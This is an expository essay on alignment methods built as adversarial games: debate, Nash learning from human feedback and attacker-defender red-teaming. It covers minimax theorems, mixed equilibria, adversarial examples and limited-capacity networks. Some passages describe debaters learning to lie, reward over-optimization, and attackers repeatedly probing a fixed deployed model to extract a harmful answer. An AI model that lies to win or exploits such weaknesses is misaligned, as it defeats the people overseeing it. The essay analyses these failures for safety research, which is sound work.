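# Alignment methods built as adversarial games, and when their equilibria mean anything

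## Zero-sum games and the alignment methods built on them

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Many alignment methods train one model towards a fixed target, such as a set of good human-written answers. Others train two learners against each other. For example, two models debate in front of a judge, or an attacking model searches for prompts that make a defending model misbehave. The vocabulary for these methods comes from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose. The usual safety argument is that training drives the two learners towards an equilibrium of the game, where the model is honest, or safe, or preferred to its rivals.

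In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) place AI debate in a much larger class of contests between neural networks, which also includes the generative adversarial networks that learn to make images by fooling a detector. They also warn that the classical theorems about equilibria can fail when the players are neural networks. A small game where the theorems hold helps show what could fail.

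### Matching pennies

Two players, Even and Odd, each put down a coin without seeing the other's choice. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. The table shows Even's payoff, which she tries to maximize.

| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Even shows heads | +1 | −1 |
| Even shows tails | −1 | +1 |

Odd's payoff is the same number with its sign reversed. One player's gain is exactly the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game.

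A pure strategy is a single fixed choice, such as "always heads", while a mixed strategy is a random choice among several, such as "toss the coin". A player's strategy class is the set of strategies the player can actually use. If Even shows heads with probability $p$ and Odd shows heads with probability $q$, Even's average payoff per round is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$.

Suppose Even shows heads 70% of the time. Odd's best response, the strategy that scores highest against this opponent, is to show tails every time, and Even then loses 0.4 pennies a round on average. But if Odd always shows tails, Even should switch to tails, then Odd should switch to heads, and so on. This switching can end only if both show heads exactly half the time. Each then averages zero whatever the other does, so neither gains by changing alone. A pair of strategies with that property is a Nash equilibrium.

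Zero is also the value of the game, the payoff that each side can secure whatever the other does. If $v(x,y)$ is Even's average payoff when she plays $x$ and Odd plays $y$, the value $v^*$ satisfies

$$\max_x \min_y v(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x v(x,y) \;=\; v^*.$$

The left-hand expression is the most Even can guarantee herself if Odd knows her strategy and picks the reply that hurts her most. In the middle expression, Even replies to Odd's strategy, which he chooses to keep her payoff as low as he can. The two expressions are equal in matching pennies, but not in every game. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that when they are equal, a player with an equilibrium strategy receives on average at least the value of the game against any opponent. This guarantee is attractive for safety work because a deployed model will meet people who were not part of its training.

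Zero-sum games also let us talk about one player's equilibrium strategy without specifying the other's. If two pairs of strategies are both equilibria, then taking one player's strategy from each pair gives an equilibrium too, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) notes. This isn't true of games in general. For example, two drivers approaching each other are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

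A player who is not at equilibrium can do worse than the value of the game, and exploitability is how much worse when the opponent best-responds. If Even shows heads 70% of the time, Even's exploitability is 0.4. If Odd shows heads 60% of the time, Odd's exploitability is 0.2, since Even can answer with heads every round. The sum of the two players' exploitabilities, here 0.6, is the duality gap, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium. (*Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) uses "exploitability" for the sum, and Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also call it the Nash gap.) If a single model plays both sides of a symmetric game, the gap is twice the model's exploitability.

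The score between two players is a poor guide to either quantity. When the 70% Even plays the 60% Odd, she wins 0.08 pennies a round and looks slightly better, although she is more exploitable. Against an Odd who tosses his coin fairly, she breaks even, so her weakness would not show in the results.

### Leaders, followers and dominant strategies

So far both players have chosen at the same time. If Even has to lay her coin face up before Odd moves, she loses every round. If she only has to announce her probabilities, and Odd cannot see the coin, she can choose heads half the time and break even on average. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits first, taking into account how the follower will reply, and the follower then plays a best response. The follower's strategy is a response to that particular leader and may be useless against another.

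Some training setups have this order built in. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) describes a selector that commits to a distribution of training instructions before the language models respond to those instructions and learn from the results.

A dominant strategy is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. Matching pennies has none, but it gains one if we change the rules so that Even wins whenever she shows heads. Heads is then never worse for her than tails, and she can learn this by playing almost any opponent, skilled or not. The exception is an Odd who always shows tails, against whom she wins with either choice. Even doesn't need to predict what Odd will do, and her best strategy stays the same as Odd learns.

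In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater, the prover, leads and the other follows with probability estimates. Answering correctly is a Stackelberg equilibrium of this protocol. Every dishonest prover strategy can be defeated by some reply, but different strategies may need different replies. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) constructs a protocol for the same class of problems in which honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. In that protocol, a single strategy, fixed in advance, defeats every lie with high probability.

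The Stackelberg guarantee is that every attack has a defense, though different attacks may need different defenses. The dominant-strategy guarantee is that a single defense works against every attack, and only this guarantee holds against an opponent who keeps changing strategy. Under the Stackelberg guarantee, a dishonest leader loses only if the follower has found the right reply, and during training the follower may not have found it yet. Li and colleagues hold that training for dominant strategies is much more stable and tractable in practice. That is plausible for these reasons, but their theorems cover which strategies exist, not how a network learns them.

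### Tuning a language model with a reward model

Most of the games below modify one standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For any prompt, a language model gives a probability to each possible response; seen this way, as a distribution over responses, the model is a policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic recipe. Developers start from a model that can already follow instructions. They collect human judgments about which of two responses is better and train a second model, the reward model, to turn such judgments into a score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Then they adjust the policy $\pi$ to maximize

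$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, also known as the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the start. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and it is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drift.

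The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards are one point apart, the better-scoring one ends up with about 73% of the probability at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, its odds are roughly 22,000 to 1.

The KL penalty is needed because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. If training optimizes the policy too hard for the reward model's score, the score keeps rising while the real quality of the responses peaks and then falls. Lambert calls this failure over-optimization and regards it as unavoidable in RLHF, because the reward is itself a learned model. He reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use the KL penalty.

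Ordinary RLHF is not a game, because the reward model stays fixed while the policy is trained. Several of the games still use RLHF's penalty for moving away from the starting model, which changes what their equilibria mean. The equilibrium policy trades off winning against staying close to that model.

### Four families of method

*Debate.* *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two agents receive the same question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and each agent maximizes its own chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game.

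*Self-play on preferences.* In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023), two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person would prefer its answer. A model trained on human comparisons estimates that probability. By that model's estimates, people would prefer the equilibrium policy's answers to any other policy's at least half the time.

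*Policy against reward model or critic.* One player chooses responses and the other chooses how to score or criticize them, so human preference data has to tie the second player's judgments to what people think. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys several versions. In some, the reward model adapts as the policy's answers change. One makes the language model the leader and the reward model the follower, and another pits a critic against a generator of reasoning steps.

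In an attacker-defender game, the attacker chooses a prompt, the defender chooses a response, and a reward model scores the pair between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one language model in both roles. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's response to any prompt scores at least zero, which they count as safe.

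### Five questions about the equilibrium

A game can lose its equilibrium when its players are limited to certain strategies. Matching pennies, for example, has no equilibrium if the players may use only pure strategies, because in each of the four outcomes one of them would have done better by showing the other side. A neural network of a given size can also represent only some strategies, and Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis point out that a game between such networks may have no Nash equilibrium.

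A game may also have many equilibria, and training may not reach the one the designer intended, so the claimed property has to hold at every equilibrium. If a debate judge cannot follow the arguments and decides by tossing a coin, for example, no debater can gain by changing strategy. Every pair of strategies is then an equilibrium, including those in which both sides lie. Irving and colleagues accordingly express their hope for debate in terms of all its Nash equilibria. The theorem of Liu and colleagues covers every equilibrium, but it assumes that a bare refusal scores zero, so the defender can always guarantee at least zero by refusing.

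An equilibrium depends only on the game's payoff, which may not measure what people want. In the attacker-defender game, a response counts as safe if the reward model gives it a score of zero or more, so a harmful response can count as safe if the model scores it too high. For debate, Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the human tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion sounds right, and they treat the adequacy of human judges as an open empirical question. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even debaters who stay honest and follow the rules can disclose information in the transcript that they should have withheld.

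Training may also fail to reach an equilibrium. Learners usually improve by gradient steps, which are small changes to their weights that raise their own payoff at that moment. Two such learners playing matching pennies can circle the half-and-half equilibrium indefinitely or spiral away from it. The average iterate, which is the mixture of all the strategies they pass through, may be close to equilibrium even when the last iterate, the strategy a developer would deploy, is not. Irving and colleagues describe a similar cycle that might occur in debate, and knew of no theory that ruled it out. Both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

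Finally, the property may not hold when play is only near the equilibrium. No practical system will play perfectly, as Irving and colleagues grant for debate and Liu and colleagues for red-teaming. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to equilibrium would miss some arguments without trying to mislead, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument". Whether the property holds depends largely on how it relates to the average score. In an attacker-defender game whose value is zero, a defender might refuse every harmful request except one, which it answers harmfully in 2% of attempts, scoring −1 each time. Its exploitability is only 0.02, but an attacker who finds that request and sends it a hundred times has about an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

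## When a zero-sum game has a value

In a zero-sum game it never hurts to choose second. A player who has to reveal a strategy first lets the opponent fit a reply to it. For any payoff $v(x,y)$, with $x$ maximizing and $y$ minimizing, this gives

$$\max_x \min_y v(x,y) \;\le\; \min_y \max_x v(x,y).$$

If the minimax and maximin differ, the game has no value and no equilibrium, because no pair of strategies can have a duality gap smaller than the difference. Minimax theorems give conditions under which that difference is zero. An argument that a model is honest or safe at equilibrium depends on either one of these theorems or a direct construction of the equilibrium.

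### Finite games

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928, for games in which each player has finitely many pure strategies and may mix them. *On General Minimax Theorems* (Sion, 1958) states it for a bilinear payoff on two simplices. A simplex is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, which is a line segment for two pure strategies and a triangle for three. A payoff is bilinear if it is linear in each player's probabilities when the other player's are fixed, as $(2p-1)(2q-1)$ is in matching pennies.

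One family of proofs, in Sion's account, works by separating convex sets, which are sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points. Suppose Odd cannot hold Even's payoff down to some number $c$. Each of Odd's mixed strategies gives a list of Even's payoffs, one for each of her pure strategies, and this list is a point in space. Because Odd can mix, these points form a convex set. The set does not touch the region where every payoff is at most $c$, since otherwise Odd could hold Even to $c$. That region is also convex, and a flat surface always separates two convex sets of this kind that do not meet. The direction perpendicular to the surface, rescaled so that its coordinates add up to one, is a mixed strategy for Even that earns her at least $c$ whatever Odd does. So for every $c$, either Odd can hold Even to $c$ or Even can secure $c$, which means the lowest payoff Odd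 can hold Even to equals the highest payoff Even can secure.

Matching pennies shows what goes wrong without mixing. If Odd cannot mix, Odd has only two points, $(1,-1)$ for heads and $(-1,1)$ for tails. Neither lies in the region where both payoffs are at most one half, so Odd cannot hold Even to one half. But no line separates the two points from that region, because their midpoint, $(0,0)$, is inside it, so Even cannot secure one half either. Mixing gives Odd the whole segment between the two points, and Odd can then hold Even to zero.

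### Infinitely many strategies

Network weights are, in theory, real numbers, so a theory of games between networks has to allow infinite strategy sets. Sion's own theorem allows them, provided each player's set is convex and compact. For a set described by finitely many real numbers, compact means that the set is bounded and contains its own limit points. The payoff must be quasi-convex in the minimizer's choice, meaning that if two strategies each keep the payoff at or below $c$ against the same opposing strategy, so does every blend of the two. It must also be quasi-concave in the maximizer's choice, meaning that if two strategies each keep the payoff at or above $c$ against the same opposing strategy, so does every blend. Finally, the payoff must be semicontinuous, which rules out certain sudden jumps. If a maximizer's strategy yields a payoff above $c$ against one of the minimizer's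 strategies, it must also do so against all sufficiently similar ones. Likewise, if a minimizer's strategy keeps the payoff below $c$ against one of the maximizer's strategies, it must also do so against all sufficiently similar ones.

Sion's proof uses each condition at a different step. Suppose there were a gap, with $c$ strictly inside it. Then every strategy of the minimizer's has a reply that scores above $c$, and every strategy of the maximizer's has a reply that scores below $c$. Semicontinuity ensures that each reply also works against all strategies in a small neighborhood of the one it answers. Compactness ensures that finitely many of these neighborhoods cover the whole strategy set, so each player needs only a finite list of replies. The blending conditions and a theorem about coverings of simplices then give a blend of the maximizer's listed strategies that scores below $c$ against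 every blend of the minimizer's, and a blend of the minimizer's listed strategies that scores above $c$ against every blend of the maximizer's. If these two blends were played against each other, the payoff would have to be both below and above $c$, which is impossible.

Without compactness the conclusion can fail badly. Suppose each player names a whole number, and the player with the larger number wins one point from the other. Mixing does not help, because if one player announces a distribution first, the other can name a number large enough to win 99% of the time, or 99.9%. The second player can therefore push the first player's expected payoff as close to −1 as they like.

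Sion gives an example for semicontinuity. Both players pick a number from 0 to 1. The minimizer gets the payoff down to 0 only by naming exactly 0 when the maximizer's number is below one half, or exactly 1 when it is one half or more. In every other case the payoff is 1. Whoever chooses second wins, although both sets are compact and convex and the payoff satisfies the blending conditions. The trouble is the jump at one half. Against a minimizer who names 1, every number just below one half scores 1, and one half itself scores 0. Thresholds of this sort are common in alignment games, where a judge may have to declare a single winner, so the condition is not a formality. (In this example mixing does repair the damage. If the minimizer tosses a coin between 0 and 1, and the maximizer tosses one between a low and a high number, each secures one half.)

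Fan's *Minimax Theorems* (1952) relaxes some of these requirements for one of the players. Only one player's strategy set needs to be compact, with the payoff semicontinuous in that player's choice, and the other player's can be any set. Fan's notion of convexity also doesn't require strategies to lie in a vector space. For any two of the minimizer's strategies and any weights, there must be a third that does at least as well as their weighted average against every opposing strategy, and the maximizer's strategies must satisfy the same condition with the roles reversed. The player without a compact set may have no optimal strategy, only strategies that guarantee a payoff arbitrarily close to the value. One-sided theorems suit games between a network with unbounded weights and an opponent with a limited range of moves, and Fan's also applies to some games between a policy and its reward model.

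Fan observes that when both sets are compact, the proof amounts to reducing the infinite game to von Neumann's finite one. The same idea gives an easy proof of Irving Glicksberg's theorem, also from 1952, that every continuous game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. In a continuous game, the pure strategies form compact sets and the payoff is continuous, but the payoff need not satisfy any convexity condition. Continuity and compactness together ensure that each strategy set has a finite grid fine enough that moving to the nearest grid point never changes the payoff by more than $\varepsilon$. Von Neumann's theorem supplies an equilibrium of the grid game, and in the full game neither player can improve on it by more than $\varepsilon$. As the grid gets finer, compactness guarantees that some sequence of these near-equilibria converges to an exact equilibrium.

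### A game with no pure equilibrium

Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give a very small example of a game on compact sets that has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Each player picks a number from 0 to 1, and the payoff is

$$v(x,y) = (x-y)^2,$$

with $x$ maximizing and $y$ minimizing. So $x$ wants to be far from $y$, and $y$ wants to be close to $x$.

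If $y$ commits first, $x$ moves to whichever end is farther away, so $y$'s best choice is the midpoint, $\tfrac12$, and the payoff is $\tfrac14$. If $x$ commits first, $y$ copies $x$ and the payoff is 0. Because these payoffs differ, no pair of fixed numbers is an equilibrium.

Both sets are compact and convex, and the payoff is smooth. It is also convex in $y$, as it should be for the minimizer. But the condition on $x$ fails. Against $y=\tfrac12$, $x=0$ and $x=1$ each earn $\tfrac14$, while their midpoint, $x=\tfrac12$, earns $0$.

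Now let $x$ choose at random. If the mixture has mean $m$, the average payoff is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-y)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(x) + (m-y)^2,$$

and $y$'s best response is to play $m$. What $x$ can secure is therefore exactly the variance of the mixture. A fixed number has variance zero. The largest variance possible on this interval is $\tfrac14$, which $x$ gets by choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability. Since $y$ can hold the payoff to $\tfrac14$ by playing $\tfrac12$, the value of the game is $\tfrac14$. Only $x$ needs to randomize. The minimizer's side is convex, so a single fixed strategy is enough there.

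A payoff is convex-concave if it is convex in the minimizer's choice and concave in the maximizer's. If the payoff is also continuous and the players choose from compact convex sets, the game always has a pure equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that without the convex-concave structure, deciding whether even an approximate pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. The problem remains NP-hard even for smooth payoffs and a fixed error tolerance.

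### Randomizing over whole networks

The payoff between two neural networks is rarely convex-concave in their weights. The standard repair is the one that worked for $x$: let each player choose a whole network at random. If one player draws network $\theta$ from a distribution $\mu$ and the other draws network $\phi$ from a distribution $\nu$, the average payoff is

$$V(\mu,\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu,\;\phi\sim\nu}\big[v(\theta,\phi)\big].$$

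$V$ is linear in $\mu$ and linear in $\nu$, however irregular $v$ is in the weights. Against a fixed opponent, the payoff of a half-and-half mixture of two distributions is the average of their separate payoffs. The convexity conditions therefore hold, and only compactness and semicontinuity need checking. Mixing two networks is different from averaging their weights, which can produce a useless network.

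Those two conditions are easy to meet on a real computer. Each weight takes one of finitely many values, so a game between two networks of fixed size is finite, and von Neumann's theorem guarantees it an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Knowing that the game is finite doesn't help us find the equilibrium, because a network with a billion 16-bit weights has up to $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings. Only equilibria in pure strategies can be missing from such a game.

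The theorem now describes a distribution over networks, though, and a developer usually deploys one network. In the game of $(x-y)^2$, suppose that $x$ draws once from the optimal mixture, gets 0, and plays 0 from then on. An opponent who notices will play 0 too, and the payoff falls from $\tfrac14$ to 0. Playing the average of the mixture's two numbers, $x=\tfrac12$, is no better, because the opponent can copy that just as easily. As in matching pennies, play against the equilibrium opponent would not reveal the weakness, since $x=0$ earns the full $\tfrac14$ when $y=\tfrac12$. In finite games generally, each strategy in an equilibrium mixture earns the game's value against the opponent's equilibrium strategy, but may earn much less against other strategies.

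To keep the guarantee, the developer would have to store several networks, pick one at random for each interaction, and keep the choice secret until the opponent has moved. A company that releases a single set of weights has in effect picked only once, and users can probe that network for as long as they like.

Language models also randomize by sampling their responses. In a single exchange, one network can therefore play the equilibrium's mixed strategy on its own, but only if it can represent the probabilities that the strategy assigns to responses.

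### The adversarial-examples game

Researchers have worked out the difference between pure and mixed equilibria most fully for image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. In the corresponding game, the classifier tries to minimize its error rate, and the attacker tries to maximize that rate by moving each input a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) and *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) reach opposite conclusions about whether this game has an equilibrium. The results are compatible because the two papers make different assumptions, and not only about randomization.

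| | Pinot and colleagues | Meunier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Two | Any finite number |
| Data | Examples of both labels can turn up anywhere in the input space | Any distribution, on a space such as ordinary Euclidean space |
| Classifier | One fixed classifier, the sign of a continuous function | A random draw from a set of classifiers, which may be unbounded |
| Attacker | Fixed attack; pays a penalty for the share of inputs moved, or for the average distance | May randomize; pays nothing |
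| Loss | Error rate | Bounded, and upper semicontinuous in the input |
| Result | No pure equilibrium | The game has a value, and at least approximate equilibria |

The proof by Pinot and colleagues starts from any classifier and an optimal attack on it. Because the attacker is penalized for moving an input, it moves only inputs that the classifier gets right and that lie close enough to the decision boundary to change sides. It therefore pushes every positive example out of a thin strip on the positive side of the boundary, but leaves the negative examples there because the classifier already gets them wrong. The strip now contains only negative examples, which the classifier still labels positive. Relabeling the strip would reduce the error, so the classifier was not a best response to the attack. Since this holds for every classifier, no pair of fixed strategies is an equilibrium.

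The argument depends on the penalty. Pinot and colleagues show, for two bell-shaped distributions on a line, that without it the attacker can push every point towards the boundary as far as the limit allows. The best boundary then stays where it was, and the two sides are in a trivial equilibrium. The argument also assumes that the classifier has a boundary. If one label is so common that always answering with it is already optimal, an attacker has nothing to gain, and that constant classifier is in equilibrium with an attacker who does nothing.

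Pinot and colleagues conclude that adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacks against it, can never produce a perfect defense, because a different attack is optimal after each round of training. That follows for fixed classifiers in this game, but the theorem does not quantify the new attack's gain, which could be very small.

Pinot and colleagues take a fixed classifier, find the optimal attack on it, and train a second classifier as a best response to that attack. A mixture that uses the first classifier most of the time and the second occasionally has a strictly lower worst-case risk than the first alone, because attacks near the boundary now work only some of the time. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, such a mixture of two networks classified 55% of images correctly against one strong attack that took the mixture into account, compared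 with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. Accuracy on unaltered images was slightly lower, at 80% compared with 83%. The figures under attack are upper limits on real robustness, since a better attack could only lower them.

Meunier and colleagues use three points on a line to show why both the attacker and the defender need to randomize. Half the data is labeled −1 and sits at 0, and the other half is labeled +1 and is split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier predicts +1 only on the far left, and another only on the far right. Each misclassifies a quarter of the unaltered data and all of it under attack. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between the classifiers, the attacker has to guess which way to push the points at 0 and is right half the time, so the error rate falls to $\tfrac34$. But if the attacker always pushes those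 points right, the defender can switch to the left-hand classifier and cut the error rate to $\tfrac12$. The attacker therefore has to toss a coin too, and then neither side gains by changing its strategy.

This game has the same structure as matching pennies. The mixture is an equilibrium only because the defender has just these two classifiers to choose from. A classifier that always answered −1 would do better than the mixture, because it would be wrong only half the time whatever the attacker did.

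Their general theorem rests on Fan's minimax theorem. The attacker's strategy is a distribution of altered data, and because no point can move farther than $\varepsilon$, the set of such distributions is convex and compact. The average loss is linear in that distribution and in the defender's mixture. Fan's theorem needs compactness on only one side, so the classifier's weights can be unbounded. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The defender is sure to have one if the set of classifiers is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights. The plain error rate is generally not lower semicontinuous, because it jumps when a small change in the weights flips a label. For that loss, an exact equilibrium exists if the set of classifiers is finite. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees the defender only mixtures that come arbitrarily close to the value.

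Randomizing helps the defender only when there is an attacker, since Meunier and colleagues show that the best mixture of classifiers does no better than the best single classifier on unaltered data. They also prove that a single classifier is enough under attack if the loss is convex in the classifier's parameters, for the same reason that $y$ did not need to randomize above. They consider this case to be of limited relevance because earlier work had shown that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack.

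Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10 and improved accuracy under attack by a little over one percentage point compared with a single network. Pinot and colleagues had reported a gain of 13 points, though with different networks and attacks. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The theorem guarantees that a good mixture exists, but that mixture may need many networks, and a given training procedure may not find it.

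In *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out that the procedure Meunier and colleagues used for networks with continuously varying weights is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. Their own method adjusts both the networks in the mixture and the probability of using each one, while the attacker draws its perturbations at random. They prove that an idealized version with infinitely small steps converges to a mixed equilibrium, but the algorithm they run takes finite steps and keeps a fixed number of networks.

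## Equilibria between neural networks of limited size

A mixed equilibrium may require many networks, but a single network might replace the mixture if it is large enough to contain them all. To see when this works, we have to distinguish a network's weights from the function or distribution they produce.

### Weights and what they produce

Consider a small network that multiplies its input $x$ first by $a$ and then by $b$, so that its output is $abx$. Suppose its player minimizes the loss $(ab-1)^2$. The loss is 0 at the weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ but 1 at their midpoint, $(0,0)$, so it is not even quasi-convex in the weights, and Sion's theorem does not apply. But the function that the network computes depends only on $c=ab$, and the loss $(c-1)^2$ is convex in $c$.

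Generative adversarial networks (GANs) have the same structure on a larger scale. A generator with weights $\theta$ turns random noise $z$ into an image $G_\theta(z)$, and a discriminator with weights $w$ estimates the probability $D_w(x)$ that an image $x$ is real. The discriminator tries to maximize, and the generator to minimize,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D_w(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1-D_w(G_\theta(z))\big)\big].$$

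This payoff is generally neither concave in $w$ nor convex in $\theta$. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, rewrite it in terms of the discriminator function $D$ and the distribution $q$ of generated images:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big].$$

Now the payoff is concave in $D$, because the logarithm is concave, and linear in $q$, because averaging over a mixture of two distributions gives the same mixture of their averages. The Wasserstein GAN, a variant that limits how steeply $D$ can change, drops the logarithms, so its payoff, $\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[D(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[D(x)]$, is bilinear. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis use the term hidden convexity for games like these, which are convex-concave in the players' outputs but not in their weights.

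A half-and-half mixture of two generators produces an image from one or the other. Averaging their outputs pixel by pixel would instead superimpose two images, and the payoff need not be convex under this kind of averaging.

A minimax theorem also needs each player's set of strategies to be convex, but the set of functions that a network of fixed size can compute is generally not convex. If a network has one input and one hidden ReLU unit, which computes $\max(0,\cdot)$ of a weighted input, its graph has at most one kink. The average of $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,x-1)$ has two kinks, so it needs a second unit. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) proves that this set is non-convex for every activation function in common use. For many of them, including ReLU, the set stays non-convex even after we add every function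 within a fixed distance of it, however large.

They also show that the set is usually not closed if the weights are unbounded. For example, networks can get closer and closer to a function with a sudden jump as their weights grow without limit, but no network equals it. A player may then have no best response, because there is always a better one. Bounding the weights solves this problem but leaves the set non-convex.

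### From a mixture to one network

Gidel and colleagues get around the non-convexity by using a large network to imitate a mixture of small ones, each with $m$ parameters. The proof first expands each player's set of options to its convex hull, which includes every average of the functions that small networks compute, or every mixture of the distributions they generate. If the weights are bounded, Sion's theorem gives this enlarged game a value and an equilibrium, though the equilibrium may involve infinitely many networks.

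The next step replaces the equilibrium mixture with a small sample from it. Draw $K$ networks at random from the mixture and give them equal weight. Against any one opponent, the sample probably does almost as well as the full mixture, and the chance that it falls short by more than $\varepsilon/2$ is at most $e^{-K\varepsilon^2/2D^2}$, where $D$ is the range of the payoff. There are infinitely many opponents, but the payoff changes by at most $L$ times the distance between two settings of the weights, so a fine enough grid of opponents stands in for all of them. If the opponent has $m$ weights of size at most $R$, the grid needs about $(4LR\sqrt m/\varepsilon)^m$ points. Once

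$$K \;\ge\; \frac{4D^2 m}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{4LR\sqrt m}{\varepsilon},$$

the chances of failure at all the grid points add up to less than one, so at least one sample must work against every opponent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of discretization as a bridge from finite games, where near-equilibria that mix only a few strategies always exist, to neural networks.

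The $K$ small networks must still be combined into one. This is easy for functions, because a large network can contain the small ones side by side and average their outputs in its last layer, which takes $Km$ parameters. For generators, the large network has to select one small generator at random instead of blending their outputs. Gidel and colleagues assume that the generator's only source of randomness is a single number between 0 and 1. They cut this interval into $K$ equal pieces, assign a small generator to each piece, and stretch the piece so that its generator receives the full range of inputs. Steep ramps made of ReLU units switch off the other generators. The ramps are not quite vertical, so a few inputs near the cuts give wrong outputs. This construction takes $m+6$ parameters per generator.

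### How small the opponent has to be

If the large network has $p$ parameters in total, this construction can protect it against opponents with about

$$m \;\approx\; \frac{\varepsilon}{2D}\sqrt{\frac{p}{\ln(4LR\sqrt p/\varepsilon)}}$$

parameters. In other words, there is a pair of $p$-parameter networks whose duality gap is at most $\varepsilon$ if we count only opponents of size $m$. The table gives $m$ when both players choose functions and $D=L=R=1$.

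| Parameters in each large network | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million | 15 | 1 | none |
| One billion | 420 | 39 | 3 |
| One trillion | 12,000 | 1,100 | 106 |

With payoffs that range over one point, a billion-parameter network can limit its losses to a tenth of a point against opponents with about 420 parameters. It would need more than $10^{22}$ parameters to get the same guarantee against a billion-parameter opponent. The constant $L$ can grow exponentially with a network's depth, but it appears only inside the logarithm, so even $L=e^{100}$ would reduce the opponents' size only from about 420 parameters to about 150.

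The guarantee is weaker when both players generate distributions. The gap then has an extra term proportional to $1/R$, and the opponent's weights can be no larger than $Rm/p$. With a billion parameters, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $R=1{,}000$, the opponent has about 340 parameters, none larger than 0.00034. A network like that produces nearly the same output whatever its input. For the opponent's weights to reach 1, the limit on the large network's weights would have to be about 3.5 million, even if $L$ stayed at 1.

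These numbers are what the proof guarantees, and a real network may hold up against much larger opponents. Gidel and colleagues also see limited opponents as a realistic goal. In the video game StarCraft II, they would like an opponent to exploit bad strategy, not to place its units in a precise pattern that breaks the other agent's vision system. That makes sense for an agent that will play against people. In safety work, though, some of the main threats are inputs that break a model in ways no ordinary user would think of, and an attacker may well use a large model to search for them.

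*Beyond Local Nash Equilibria for Adversarial Networks* (Oliehoek, Savani and colleagues, 2019) limits the opponent's search instead of its size. Its algorithm keeps a list of networks for each player and solves the finite game between the two lists, which gives each player a mixture of its networks. It then trains a new network for each player against the other's mixture, adds both to the lists, and repeats. It stops when this training no longer finds an improvement, and the paper calls the resulting pair of mixtures a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium. If the training always comes within $\varepsilon$ of a best response, the result is an ordinary equilibrium up to $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, a more thorough search could still find a better reply.

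### Colonel Blotto

Gidel and colleagues tested whether a single pair of networks can learn to play the Colonel Blotto game well. Two commanders divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and the side with more soldiers on a battlefield wins it. With equal armies and three battlefields, any fixed division loses to an opponent who gives up one battlefield and outnumbers it on the other two, so a good player has to randomize.

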